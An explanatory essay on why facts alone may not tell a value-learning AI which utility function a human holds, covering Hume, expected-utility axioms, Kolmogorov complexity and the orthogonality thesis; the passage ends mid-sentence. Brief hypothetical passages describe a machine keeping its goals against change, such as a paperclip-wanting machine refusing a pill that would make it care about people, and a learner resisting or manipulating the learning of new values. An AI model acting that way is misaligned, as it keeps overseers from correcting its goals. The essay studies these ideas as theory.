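# Why facts alone do not tell a learner which utility function a human holds

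## Utility functions, facts and values, and how information is measured

Value learning is the part of AI research that tries to build machines that infer from data what people want, so that nobody has to write the goals in by hand. It raises the old philosophical question of whether a machine that knew enough facts would thereby know what people value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, drew on the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume to argue that it would not. He set out the argument around 2016 on Arbital, an online encyclopedia project that published much of his writing on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend).

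Arbital's *Value-laden* gives the example of an AI that must cure cancer without important side effects. If the cure raises the patient's level of thyroid-stimulating hormone, which regulates the thyroid gland, by 5%, that probably matters little. If it raises serotonin, a chemical that affects mood, by 5% and the patient's emotional state changes markedly, most people would call that important. Both are 5% changes in the concentration of a molecule, and nothing in the chemistry identifies one as more important than the other.

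A cure changes many variables at once. On Yudkowsky's account, a variable is important when people's utility function evaluates it directly or when a change in it alters how well they can expect things to go. Deciding which variables are important therefore has a factual part and an evaluative part. A good enough biologist, human or machine, will discover that serotonin affects mood, and would also discover it if a 5% rise in thyroid hormone foreshadowed an illness. But biology does not establish that mood and illness matter while the hormone level in itself does not.

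The argument behind the example has three steps:

1. A utility function can take any form over any variables, and its holder need be neither irrational nor mistaken about the world. This is the claim of free variation.
2. Among all those possible functions, it takes a large amount of information to specify the human one.
3. Knowing the facts does not supply that information.

Yudkowsky calls this gap a "Humean degree of freedom". In *Humean degree of freedom*, a page he last edited in March 2016, he wrote that a mind has one wherever some quantity, label or concept depends on the choice of utility function. He also used "important impact" as his example there. Such a category is value-laden, meaning that an agent cannot reliably find its boundary without information about human goals. "Poison" means roughly a substance that harms a person, though it looks like a term of chemistry, so people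 who agree about everything vodka does to the liver can still disagree about whether it is a poison. "Person" is a harder case, which Arbital illustrates with programmers who teach a machine the word using rocks, shoes, cats and three named human beings, but never think to include a brain in cryonic suspension. By most simple physical measures, the frozen brain is more like the rocks than the three people.

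Learning what people value is a separate problem from getting a machine to act on those values. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, observed that a self-improving machine that cannot follow general relativity will tend to fix that defect as it gets better at understanding the world, whereas a machine that wants paperclips has no reason to change that goal. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, also held that learning values differs from learning facts, but because the learner's existing values may lead it to resist or manipulate the learning of new ones. That difficulty would remain even if the facts fully determined what people value. The three-step argument concerns the earlier stage, when a perfectly willing machine tries to find out what the human utility function is.

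### Utility functions, policies and planners

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and an agent that has one prefers options with higher expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities.

A cancer patient assigns a utility of 10 to a cure that leaves her mood unchanged, 6 to a cure that permanently flattens it, and 0 to no cure. Treatment A always cures and always flattens mood, so its expected utility is 6. Treatment B never affects mood but cures only 70% of the time, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. She chooses B. Another patient agrees with her on every medical fact, including the odds, but does not care about mood. He assigns 10 to either kind of cure and 0 to no cure, so A's expected utility is 10 and B's is 7, and he chooses A.

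The scale and zero point of these numbers have no meaning. Doubling all of the woman's numbers and adding 3 gives 23, 15 and 3. Treatment A then has a utility of 15 and treatment B has an expected utility of 0.7 × 23 + 0.3 × 3 = 17, so she still chooses B. In general, if U describes an agent's preferences, then so does aU + b for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. A negative a reverses every preference. The ratios between differences do have meaning. The mood-flattening cure lies 60% of the way from no cure to the clean one, so she would be indifferent between A and a version of B that worked six times in ten.

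Real people may not have a utility function at all, and Yudkowsky supposed one only for the sake of the example. People make choices that contradict one another, and no single function fits those choices. *What is ambitious value learning?* is an essay on whether a machine could learn a utility function good enough to let it do better by people than they do by themselves. In the discussion under it, one participant replied to this worry that if all possible courses of action can be ranked from worst to best, then there is a function for which the best course is optimal. Another objected that "best" is itself a value word, which nobody has reduced to anything measurable. The objection seems right, but it does not change the three steps, because a machine needs at least as much help to find out what to do for people who have no tidy utility function.

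Most practical work deals with choices spread over time, which requires a few more terms. Suppose a nurse adjusts a patient's dose every morning. The *state* is the situation she faces, including the blood levels, the temperature and the hour. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as raising the dose. Her *policy* is the rule that determines what she does in every state, including states that never come up. In problems of this kind, the utility function takes the form of a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state and action, and the agent tries to maximize the sum over time. According to *What is ambitious value learning?*, it makes no material difference whether one works with utilities or rewards, provided that either can depend on the whole history. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, also counted loss functions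 and preference orderings as equivalents.

A *planner* is the map from a reward function to a policy, and it contains all of an agent's skill and bias. Suppose two nurses want the same things for a patient, but one reads the charts correctly and the other habitually misreads them. They share a reward function but have different planners, and so follow different policies. An observer sees the doses change but can't see the reward function and the planner separately. Imitating a nurse requires only her policy, but treating the patient better than she does requires knowing which of her actions were mistakes. For that purpose, inverse reinforcement learning, the standard technique for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, has to separate the reward function from the planner.

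### Hume's two claims

Yudkowsky's argument relies on two of Hume's claims that people often confuse with each other. They appear in different books of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40).

In *Of the influencing motives of the will* (book 2, part 3, section 3, or 2.3.3 for short), Hume argued that passions, a word he used for desires as well as emotions, cannot be contrary to reason. A belief can be false because it represents something else, but a passion represents nothing. He thought that being angry is no more a claim about some other object than being thirsty or over five feet tall. He allowed that people call a passion unreasonable when it rests on the supposed existence of something that does not exist, or when the person picks means that will not bring about the end, but in both cases he placed the fault in a judgement. For example, a man who longs for a fruit because he thinks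 it delicious stops longing for it once he learns that it is not. Where no false judgement is involved, Hume held that even preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" is not contrary to reason.

In modern terms, true beliefs and sound reasoning do not limit the numbers a utility function assigns to outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* reports that scholars disagree about whether Hume thought reason at least requires people to take the known means to their ends. Expected utility theory does require this, so Yudkowsky needs Hume's claim about ends but not the more sceptical reading, in which reason does not require even that.

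The other claim is about inference. In the last paragraph of *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* (3.1.1), Hume complained that moral writers make statements about what *is* for some time, then switch without notice to what *ought* to be. He thought an "ought" expresses a new relation, and he could not see how it might follow from premises that contain no such relation. On the reading that dominated the twentieth century, this amounts to a law of logic: no evaluative conclusion follows from purely factual premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several rival readings. On one, Hume meant only that strict demonstration cannot yield moral conclusions, and his claim did not cover probable reasoning. On another, a person needs feeling to first form the ideas of virtue and vice, but may then be able to reason from facts to moral conclusions.

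The three-step argument uses both claims. The passage on the scratched finger supports free variation, and the passage on "is" and "ought" supports the third step. Yudkowsky treats "important" as an "ought" term and concludes that a machine will not learn where the important variables are just by getting better at factual questions. Neither claim commits him to moral relativism. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* presents the related idea that an agent of any intelligence may have almost any goal. It describes which agents can exist and does not judge whether all moralities are equally good.

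However, 3.1.1 is difficult to apply to a machine. The machine in the cancer example only has to find out that people care about mood, which is a fact about people. It does not have to deduce that it ought to protect the patient's mood. Hume recognised that there are such facts. Just before his famous paragraph on "is" and "ought", he asked readers to examine a wilful murder from every side, and predicted that they would not find the vice in it until they looked inward and found a feeling of disapproval. He called this "a matter of fact", though one of feeling. So the gap between "is" and "ought" cannot by itself show that a machine with *all* the facts, including those about human feelings, would be ignorant of human values. The third step needs a separate argument, whose strength depends on which facts the machine has.

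### Measuring information

To claim that something takes "a large amount of information" one needs a measure, and Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, named his: human values are complicated in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. Compare two strings of sixteen digits:

- 0101010101010101
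- 0110100010111001

A short program can print the upper string by writing "01" eight times. The lower string looks like the record of sixteen coin tosses, and there may be no shorter way to print it than to include the whole string in the program. The difference in length is trivial for sixteen digits, but it becomes large for a million, because the program for the alternating string hardly grows while the program for a million coin tosses is almost certainly about a million bits long.

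Conditional complexity, written K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. Let y be the coin-toss string above and let x be 1001011101000110. On its own, x looks as patternless as y, but a very short program can produce x from y because x is y with every digit flipped. The third step of the argument is that K(x|y) is still large when x is the human utility function and y is everything the machine knows. Arbital puts this informally, saying that a machine with an excellent predictive model of the world (a world model) will have convenient terms for "thyroid" and "serotonin" but may still need a long message in those terms to specify the boundary of "bad impact".

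These lengths depend on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another through an interpreter, so switching languages changes K(x) by at most the length of that interpreter, however long x is. This constant hardly matters for very long objects, but it may matter a good deal for human values. One can think of a human brain as a language in which "bad side effect" is a single short word. An interpreter that translates this language for a machine would have to contain most of what the word means to people. Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate the task because they hear two or three plain words and do not notice how much of the meaning they supply themselves.

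A broad category can also be simpler than a narrow one inside it. The collection of all possible books can be described in one line, but specifying a particular book takes as much text as the book itself. Similarly, "any side effect at all" may be far easier to convey to a machine than "any side effect that people mind". For this reason, Yudkowsky suggested that designers might ask for as few effects of any kind as possible and have a human operator check the ones that remain.

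K(x|y) measures only the length of the missing message, and a short message can be indispensable. In the example with the flipped digits, "flip every digit" is a very short instruction, but someone who has only y has no reason to prefer it to "leave the digits alone". Evidence that the facts leave something out therefore does not establish that they leave out a lot of information.

### Four bodies of fact

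*Complexity of value* is explicit about what y is: Yudkowsky had in mind a machine that has to be complete as it stands and takes in no further data from humans. *Value-laden* is less definite, and describes a machine with a very good predictive model of the world. Such a model would include patients, and would predict that they complain about a change of mood but don't mention a thyroid reading. So y could refer to at least four different bodies of fact.

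**The world without people** consists of physics, chemistry and whatever else would be true if nobody had ever lived. A machine could learn from these facts what each molecule does to a cell, but it would find no evidence that anyone cares about the effect.

**Everything people do.** In this case, the machine has the complete human policy, including what each person would do in situations that never arise. Under that policy, patients stop taking drugs that dull them and ignore hormone levels they cannot feel. They also skip treatments they want.

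**Facts about what happens in people's brains and what they say** include the processes that produce their behaviour, and the reports, complaints, laws and novels in which they describe what matters to them. Speech is also behaviour, but unlike swallowing a pill, it has content that a listener can interpret, so it belongs in this category.

People's **considered judgements** are the views they would reach about their own values with more knowledge and time to think. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant said his values were his reflective life goals, not the desire for comfort and esteem that his behaviour would reveal. Someone replied that even reflective goals may depend on which arguments a person happens to hear. People have not yet made most of these judgements, so a machine would have to work out what they would be.

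Whether facts supply values depends on which of the four kinds of fact is meant. For the world without people, Yudkowsky's conclusion is close to undeniable. For considered judgements the position is nearly reversed, since many people would say that a machine which really had them would already have the values, and the difficulty is in getting them. The real disagreement is about behaviour, brains and speech. It appears briefly in the same discussion, where one speaker proposes pointing the machine at all the data about human beings, since a pointer is short however complicated the thing it points to. The other answers that the pointer is not short, because somebody has to specify what counts as the human, which of a person's inconsistent choices to believe, and how to read a brain.

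## Why a utility function can be about anything

Much of the support for free variation, the first of the three steps, comes from the mathematics of expected utility. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the conditions under which a utility function can represent someone's preferences. These conditions restrict only how the preferences relate to one another, not what they are about.

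### The five axioms

The conditions, which decision theorists call axioms, cover preferences between outcomes and between lotteries. A lottery is a gamble that leads to various outcomes with known probabilities, and a compound lottery has other lotteries among its prizes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook of decision theory, lists five axioms, in which A, B and C may be outcomes or lotteries:

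1. *Completeness.* For any A and B, the agent prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity.* An agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and the same goes for indifference.
3. *Continuity.* If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B but worse than A, and another is worse than B but better than C.
4. *Independence.* If A is at least as good as B, then a chance x of A, and otherwise C, is at least as good as the same chance x of B, and otherwise C.
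5. *Reduction.* The agent is indifferent between lotteries that give the same outcomes with the same overall probabilities, however many stages they have.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The harder direction, from the axioms to the utility function, lets economists treat consistent choices as evidence of utilities. The easier direction shows that a utility function can be about anything, because anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms, whatever the utilities are.

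Suppose the cancer patient who cares about her mood has an eccentric cousin who wants only for her level of thyroid-stimulating hormone to rise as far as possible. The two agree on all the medical facts, including how each outcome would affect the hormone. The cousin's utility is the percentage rise in that level.

| Outcome | Rise in hormone level | Her utility | Her cousin's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
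| Cure, mood unchanged | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| Cure, mood flattened | 5% | 6 | 5 |
| No cure | 20% | 0 | 20 |

They rank the three outcomes in opposite orders, yet both satisfy every axiom. Completeness holds because expected utilities are numbers, and of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. Transitivity holds because if one number is larger than a second, and the second is larger than a third, then the first is larger than the third.

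To check continuity, we can compare lotteries with the mood-flattening cure, which both of them rank in the middle. She values that cure at 6. She values an 80% chance of the clean cure, with no cure otherwise, at 8 and a 50% chance at 5, so one lottery is better than the middle outcome and the other is worse. Her cousin values the middle outcome at 5. He values a 50% chance of no cure, with the clean cure otherwise, at 10 and a 10% chance at 2. In general, raising the probability of the better prize from 0 to 1 raises expected utility continuously from the value of the worst outcome to the value of the best, so some lotteries are always better than the middle outcome and others are worse.

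Independence can be proved in one line of algebra. If A, B and C have expected utilities a, b and c, the two mixtures have expected utilities xa + (1 − x)c and xb + (1 − x)c, which differ by x(a − b). Mixing in C therefore shrinks the gap between A and B but can't reverse it. The woman prefers the clean cure to the mood-flattening one by 10 to 6, and if a coin toss decides whether she gets a cure at all, she still prefers the clean one by 5 to 3. Her cousin prefers the mood-flattening cure by 5 to 0, and by 12.5 to 10 with the same coin toss. Reduction holds because expected utility depends only on the final probabilities. Half a chance of half a chance of the clean cure is worth 2.5 to the woman, the same as a quarter chance.

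None of the steps in this argument depend on what the numbers measure. The steps would all still hold if the cousin cared about the number of paperclips in the world, or about the hormone level multiplied by the number of paperclips.

The axioms do rule out some combinations of preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone with these preferences who has C will pay a penny to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, which leaves him where he began but three pence poorer. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out a flaw in this familiar argument. If he foresees the whole sequence, he will stop at B, because he prefers B to C and knows that swapping B for A would lead him back to C. But in a more elaborate sequence, even a far-sighted person with these preferences pays a penny to keep an A that he could have kept for nothing. Either way,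 the argument counts only against holding all three preferences together. Giving up any one would break the cycle, and the axioms provide no reason to give up one rather than another.

Some people have argued for stricter limits on the *form* of a utility function, including two that concern time. One is that the value of having something on a given day should not depend on what happens on other days. The other is that delaying two options equally should never reverse a preference between them. Together they force the value of a life into the form v₁ + δv₂ + δ²v₃ and so on, where v₁ is the value of today's events, v₂ that of tomorrow's, and δ is a fixed discount for each further day. The textbook's chapter *Separability* rejects both as general requirements of rationality. Someone who enjoys an occasional glass of wine, but doesn't want one every day, violates both and seems sane. The second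 limit looks more reasonable for someone who prefers £100 today to £105 tomorrow, but £105 in eleven days to £100 in ten, because in ten days he will disagree with his earlier plan.

### Why a wrong goal does not correct itself

Yudkowsky used the case of Gandhi and a pill to explain why a clever agent with a strange utility function would not correct it. Gandhi does not want to kill anyone, and someone offers him a pill that would make him want to. He foresees that he would kill people if he took it. He judges that future by his current preferences and ranks it very low, so he refuses. He might be content with his new preferences after taking the pill, but that does not affect his decision now. For the same reason, a machine that wants only paperclips would turn down a pill that made it care about people. Yudkowsky calls such goals *reflectively consistent*, meaning that an agent that has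 them and can modify itself will, other things being equal, choose to keep them.

A mistaken belief is different. Suppose a doctor believes that a drug lowers blood pressure when it actually raises it. Her predictions fail whenever she takes a reading, and she has a reason to revise the belief, because she needs accurate predictions for almost anything she might want to do. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that failed predictions correct beliefs, but nothing corrects a utility function. The cousin makes no prediction by wanting a high hormone level. If the level falls, he will be disappointed, but his disappointment is not evidence that he should have wanted something else.

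However, the distinction between beliefs and goals does not exactly match the distinction between what corrects itself and what does not. Yudkowsky noted that an agent's prior (the probabilities it starts from before seeing any evidence) is also stable under reflection, since the agent will want its successors to have the same prior or an updated version of it. Evidence can also correct people's false beliefs about their own goals. A value learner's estimate of what a patient wants is a belief too, so evidence can correct it where that evidence distinguishes between possible utility functions.

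Agents sometimes have reason to change their final goals, the things they want for their own sake. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists several such situations. An agent whose goals are visible to others might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, so that they will trust it with a deal. It might change its goals to please someone who has preferences about them, or because it already wants to become more compassionate. It might even delete part of its utility function because that part is unlikely ever to matter enough to justify the storage it uses. In each case, the agent judges the change by the goals it has beforehand. People can be more relaxed about changing their final goals. Bostrom's example is someone who decides to have a child and expects to come to value the child for its own sake, although he may not even like children when he decides.

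A designer could try giving a machine a goal about goals. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's page, one participant suggested building a machine whose goal is to defer to human judgement, so that it would adopt whatever settings people endorsed on reflection. Yudkowsky suspected that this only moves the same unsolved problems into the part of the machine that models humans.

### Intelligence and final goals

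Bostrom's version of the *orthogonality thesis* is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than that.

The thesis has exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a very complicated goal. A goal may also have to be connected to the system's decisions before it counts as the system's own, and that connection takes some processing power. An intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, considered the thesis false if taken literally. He therefore excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that the agent would need, say,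 twenty years each time it checked what it wanted. He also restricted the thesis to which agents can exist, leaving aside whether an existing agent could move freely from one goal to another.

Armstrong's argument for the restricted thesis begins with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes any reward signal it is given. No computer could run AIXI, but one can imagine asking such an agent to design a practical machine that pursues some goal G. Anyone who denies that an efficient machine could have goal G must hold that even this designer would fail, and that a human society would also fail if it had a million years, huge resources and a strong motive, such as a powerful being's threat to destroy that society. Armstrong found these claims extraordinarily strong. It is hard to see what would support them for a goal like raising someone's hormone level.

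The thesis fits well with Hume's theory of motivation, on which beliefs move people to act only when combined with a desire. If that theory is true, an agent will not acquire a new final goal just by learning more. But Bostrom argued that the thesis can be true even if the theory is false. Suppose that some beliefs do motivate people directly, so that anyone who understands that suffering is bad feels some pull to prevent it. A very intelligent agent might still have a standing desire for paperclips strong enough to override that pull. Or it might never form the belief, despite its intelligence. Or its design might be so alien that nothing in it corresponded to a human belief or desire, even though it was good at steering the world towards some outcome.

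### Pain on a future Tuesday

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that some preferences are irrational in themselves. Bostrom quotes an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a man cares in the usual way about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will come on a Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day, but when Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit stipulated that this indifference has no further explanation and is "a bare fact".

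On any given Monday, this man's preferences satisfy all five axioms, so if he is irrational, it is because of what he cares about. To show that the axioms hold, one can assign a utility of 0 to pain on a future Tuesday and a negative utility, proportional to its intensity, to pain on any other day, then check the axioms as before.

Sharon Street's paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* defends a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on Tuesdays. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that criticizes her argument, she distinguished two versions of the case. In the first, his preferences change at midnight, so on Monday he arranges an agonizing operation that he tries to escape on Tuesday. It is almost as if a new agent took over his body every Tuesday, which raises the separate question of whether the Monday man wrongs the Tuesday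 man. In the second, he is indifferent to the pain even while he feels it. Street thought this man seems less irrational when we picture him in detail. He would be emotionally calm and would not suffer in the ordinary way, rather like a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the pain of hot coals.

The blog post objects that the calm man doesn't really care about the day of the week. If he were locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he could infer that it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. His preferences may therefore track how pain feels, which is an ordinary thing to care about. To isolate the date, the post describes a machine that can produce any experience and has the man choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, the operators may convince him that it is Wednesday so that his detachment does not set in.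 Choosing Wednesday would mean that he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, while choosing Tuesday would mean that his apparent reasonableness was an illusion.

This is a good criticism of Street's calm man, but the post relies on intuition when it calls real indifference to Tuesdays irrational. Bostrom did not take a side. He needed only that Parfit's man could be excellent at predicting and planning, even if he lacked some sensitivity to reasons that full rationality requires. Likewise, a value learner has to consider any utility function that a capable and well-informed agent might have, whether or not philosophers would call that agent rational. And if Parfit is right, utility functions can still vary almost as freely. A ban on caring about arbitrary dates would exclude his man, but would allow both a patient who cares about her mood and one who doesn't.

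### How finely to divide outcomes

John Broome objected that the axioms may not restrict anything. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he defined a Humean as someone who believes that no individual preference can be irrational. A moderate Humean also believes that some combinations of preferences, such as cycles, are irrational, while an extreme Humean does not. Broome argued that nobody can consistently be a moderate Humean. Free variation, as Yudkowsky uses it, is a moderate Humean position.

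His argument concerns the way decision theorists deal with apparent violations of the axioms. A famous one comes from the economist Maurice Allais. An urn contains 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue, and people make two choices about a single draw:

- Option A pays £1,000 on green or blue. Option B pays £1,200 on green only.
- Option C pays £1,000 whatever happens. Option D pays £1,000 on red, £1,200 on green and nothing on blue.

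Many people choose B and C. If u is the utility of a sum of money and u(£0) = 0, choosing B over A requires 0.19 × u(£1,200) to be greater than 0.20 × u(£1,000). Choosing C over D requires u(£1,000) to be greater than 0.80 × u(£1,000) + 0.19 × u(£1,200), which simplifies to 0.20 × u(£1,000) being greater than 0.19 × u(£1,200). No utilities for money can satisfy both requirements.

The usual remedy is to describe the outcomes more fully. Drawing the blue ball pays nothing under either D or B, but someone who chose D had a 99% chance of at least £1,000 and may feel very frustrated, while someone who chose B never had much hope of winning. If the frustration matters to people, these are different outcomes, and the contradiction disappears. Similarly, a mother with one treat and two children might rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child directly. If the only outcomes are "Abbie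 gets it" and "Ben gets it", the coin toss is worth the average of the two and cannot be better than both. If the outcomes also include whether she was fair, the coin toss can be worth more than giving the treat directly to either child.

Broome worried that transitivity would rule out nothing if people could always divide outcomes more finely. He described a man named Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him, and Rome to the mountains because the mountains frighten him. But he prefers the mountains to staying at home, because refusing the mountains would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle, which transitivity forbids. Yet Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the mountains. He then has four outcomes, which he can rank without a cycle. Broome thought the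 only way to limit such replies was to accept that some differences cannot rationally matter to anyone. But that would make some individual preferences irrational, which no Humean can accept.

*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends the moderate Humean on the grounds that decision theory assumes from the start that a problem's description includes everything relevant to the agent. Maurice's two descriptions therefore cannot both be complete. He is irrational if he cares only about the three destinations, but not if he really does care about looking like a coward, because then the description with four outcomes is the right one. The axioms apply only once someone has established which description is correct.

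This seems right, but it is of little use to an observer who sees only what Maurice chooses, since the observer can always find some description that makes his choices consistent. The effect of Broome's dilemma on the three-step argument therefore depends on whether people may divide outcomes as they like. If they may, a learner has even more utility functions to consider, and Yudkowsky's conclusion gets stronger. If some differences cannot rationally matter, free variation is false as stated. But a rule about which differences can matter would presumably have to allow people to care about cowardice and forbid them to care about Tuesdays, and a machine could hardly apply it without already knowing a good deal about what matters.

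### Reason as a source of ends

Many moral realists, who believe in moral facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion, would say that reason restricts ends much more tightly than this. Armstrong cited Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) as an example of a view on which reason imposes ends. Gewirth argued that every agent must accept a "Principle of Generic Consistency", which requires it to respect all other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. In 2013, A. Kornai started from Gewirth's argument in work on the morality of AI. On such a view, a sufficiently intelligent machine would behave morally even if no one gave it the right goals.

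Bostrom replied that moral facts might exist, and that fully understanding them might even motivate anyone to act on them. But he argued that an agent could reason flawlessly about means and ends and still lack the faculty needed to understand moral facts. Armstrong set aside the dispute about moral realism, which he believed experiments could not currently resolve, and asked what people could build. Nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block the detonation because people will die, and he wondered whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would be any different.

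A realist can accept Bostrom's reply and still reject free variation. If the badness of suffering is a fact, and grasping it would make any agent care, then an agent that doesn't care about suffering has failed to grasp that fact. Free variation would hold only for agents that might be ignorant of moral facts. This objection hardly affects the cancer example, however. The machine could conclude from Gewirth's principle that it must respect the patient's freedom and well-being, but it still wouldn't know whether her well-being depends on her mood or on her hormone level.

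### Utility over complete worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski accepted expected utility theory but criticized a common picture of it that he calls "reductive utility". In this picture, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, a utility function gives every world a number, and a computer program could calculate that number to any desired accuracy.

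The last condition excludes even some utility functions that are easy to state. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever pushes a certain button and −10 if it never does. We can write each possible history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent pushes the button and a 0 on every other day. Given the history of all zeros, a program that computes this utility function must eventually stop and print roughly −10. By then it will have read only a finite number of digits, say the first million. If the agent instead pushes the button on the day after those million days, the program will read the same million zeros and again print roughly −10, when the right answer is 10. So no program can compute this utility function, yet an agent that ranked lotteries by it would satisfy all five axioms.

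Demski sketched the Jeffrey–Bolker framework to show that expected utility theory can do without this picture. In this framework, agents assign utilities directly to events, and there need not be any complete worlds. It mainly requires that an event's value equal the average value of the ways it could happen, weighted by their probabilities. If the cancer patient thinks a cure is equally likely to leave her mood unchanged or to flatten it, then "I am cured" is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 to her, and she can work this out without considering the rest of the universe. Similarly, the agent with the button needs only a probability that it will ever push the button, which it can lower each day.

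Demski's preferred position relies more on logical induction, a theory of how to form reasonable expectations about questions one has not yet settled by calculation. Under this approach, an agent does not need a utility function at all, and it may revise its expectations however it likes as long as nobody can too easily exploit them with a series of bets. A reviewer who commented under the essay agreed that people's preferences seem to concern things like human welfare and not quantum fields, but thought the Jeffrey–Bolker framework offered only a hint of a solution. Demski had not specified, the reviewer said, what language the propositions are in or how their values change with new observations. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions.

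None of this restricts what an agent can care about. If Demski is right, agents can have preferences that the reductive picture excludes. His essay does complicate writing a utility function in terms of physics. If the universe consists of quarks and the patient cares about her mood, a utility function of quarks has to include a way to detect her mood.

### Possible and probable

Free variation is a claim about which utility functions are possible, and it does not make them all equally likely. Bostrom noted in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings. He also pictured human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds. The brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are nearly identical in structure, though the two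 seem very different to other people. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about things like food, injury and its offspring, because it too would have evolved. The cousin who cares only about a hormone level is possible but very unlikely.

Machines need not have evolved, and Bostrom thought in 2012 that it would probably be easier to build one that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi than one that valued human welfare. But nobody picks a machine's goals at random, and Armstrong expected the first human-level systems to come from particular teams with particular aims. These teams might train their systems through interaction with people, and would be trying to give them goals from a narrow range. They might fail, or succeed and then realize that those goals were not what they wanted. For such teams, he thought, the thesis mattered in practice mainly as a warning that high intelligence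 does not guarantee good goals.

A value learner can use the fact that some utility functions are more likely than others. A learner told only that the patient's preferences satisfied the axioms would have no reason to think that she cared about her mood rather than her hormone level. If it were also told that she was human, it could reasonably guess that she cared about her mood, but only if it already had some information about what humans tend to care about.

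## How much information it takes to pick out the human one

The second step of Yudkowsky's argument is that a value learner needs a lot of this information, and part of the case for this is simple counting.

### Counting utility functions

Suppose that three yes-or-no variables describe everything about the outcome of a treatment: whether it cures the patient, whether her mood changes and whether her hormone level rises. They can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. If a utility function can only rate each outcome as good or bad, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible utility functions, and singling one out takes 8 bits, one for each outcome. In general, n variables give 2ⁿ outcomes, k levels of value give k^(2ⁿ) utility functions, and singling one out takes 2ⁿ × log₂ k bits. (This slightly overcounts preferences, because a function that rates everything good and one that rates everything bad both describe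 an agent who is indifferent to everything.)

The number of bits needed to specify a utility function doubles with each new variable only if the function follows no pattern. An *additive* utility function gives each variable a weight and adds up the weights of the variables that are "yes". If each weight takes 8 bits, a function of n variables takes 8n bits.

| Variables | Outcomes | Bits for any good-or-bad function | Bits for an additive function with 8-bit weights |
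|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 80 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 160 |

The additive function takes more bits in the top row only because its weights have 256 levels. An arbitrary function of twenty variables would take 8,388,608 bits if each outcome also had 256 levels.

Real values are not purely additive. For example, the patient's mood matters only if she is alive. But with twenty variables, giving each pair its own 8-bit weight adds 190 weights and raises the total from 160 bits to 1,680, which is still far below a million. So the amount of information needed to specify the human utility function depends on how much structure the function has, and we can't infer it from free variation.

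### Why most strings cannot be shortened

A similar count shows that most strings have no short description. A string of L bits can be shortened by more than c bits only if a program of at most L − c − 1 bits prints it. There are only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(L−c−1) = 2^(L−c) − 1 such programs, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in 2^c of the 2^L strings of length L can be shortened that much.

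Yudkowsky used this fact in *Complexity of value*, where he wrote that fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. This is true, but it greatly understates how rare such strings are. Ten bytes are 80 bits, so fewer than one in 2⁷⁹, or about one in 600,000 billion billion, can be compressed that much. He may have counted the ten bytes as ten bits, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰.

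The correct figure makes his point look stronger, but it applies to strings drawn at random, so it cannot show that human values are among the strings that don't compress. Most files on a computer do compress, because people and programs made them and they are full of patterns. A string can also look random and still compress, as the first million digits of pi do, since a short program prints them. No general procedure can find the length of the shortest program for every string, so nobody could settle the question by feeding a description of human values into a computer.

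### The complexity-of-value thesis

Yudkowsky therefore needed reasons to think that human values in particular are complicated. He made three claims, which together would imply that no simple goal, written by hand, would lead a machine to produce an adequate amount of value:

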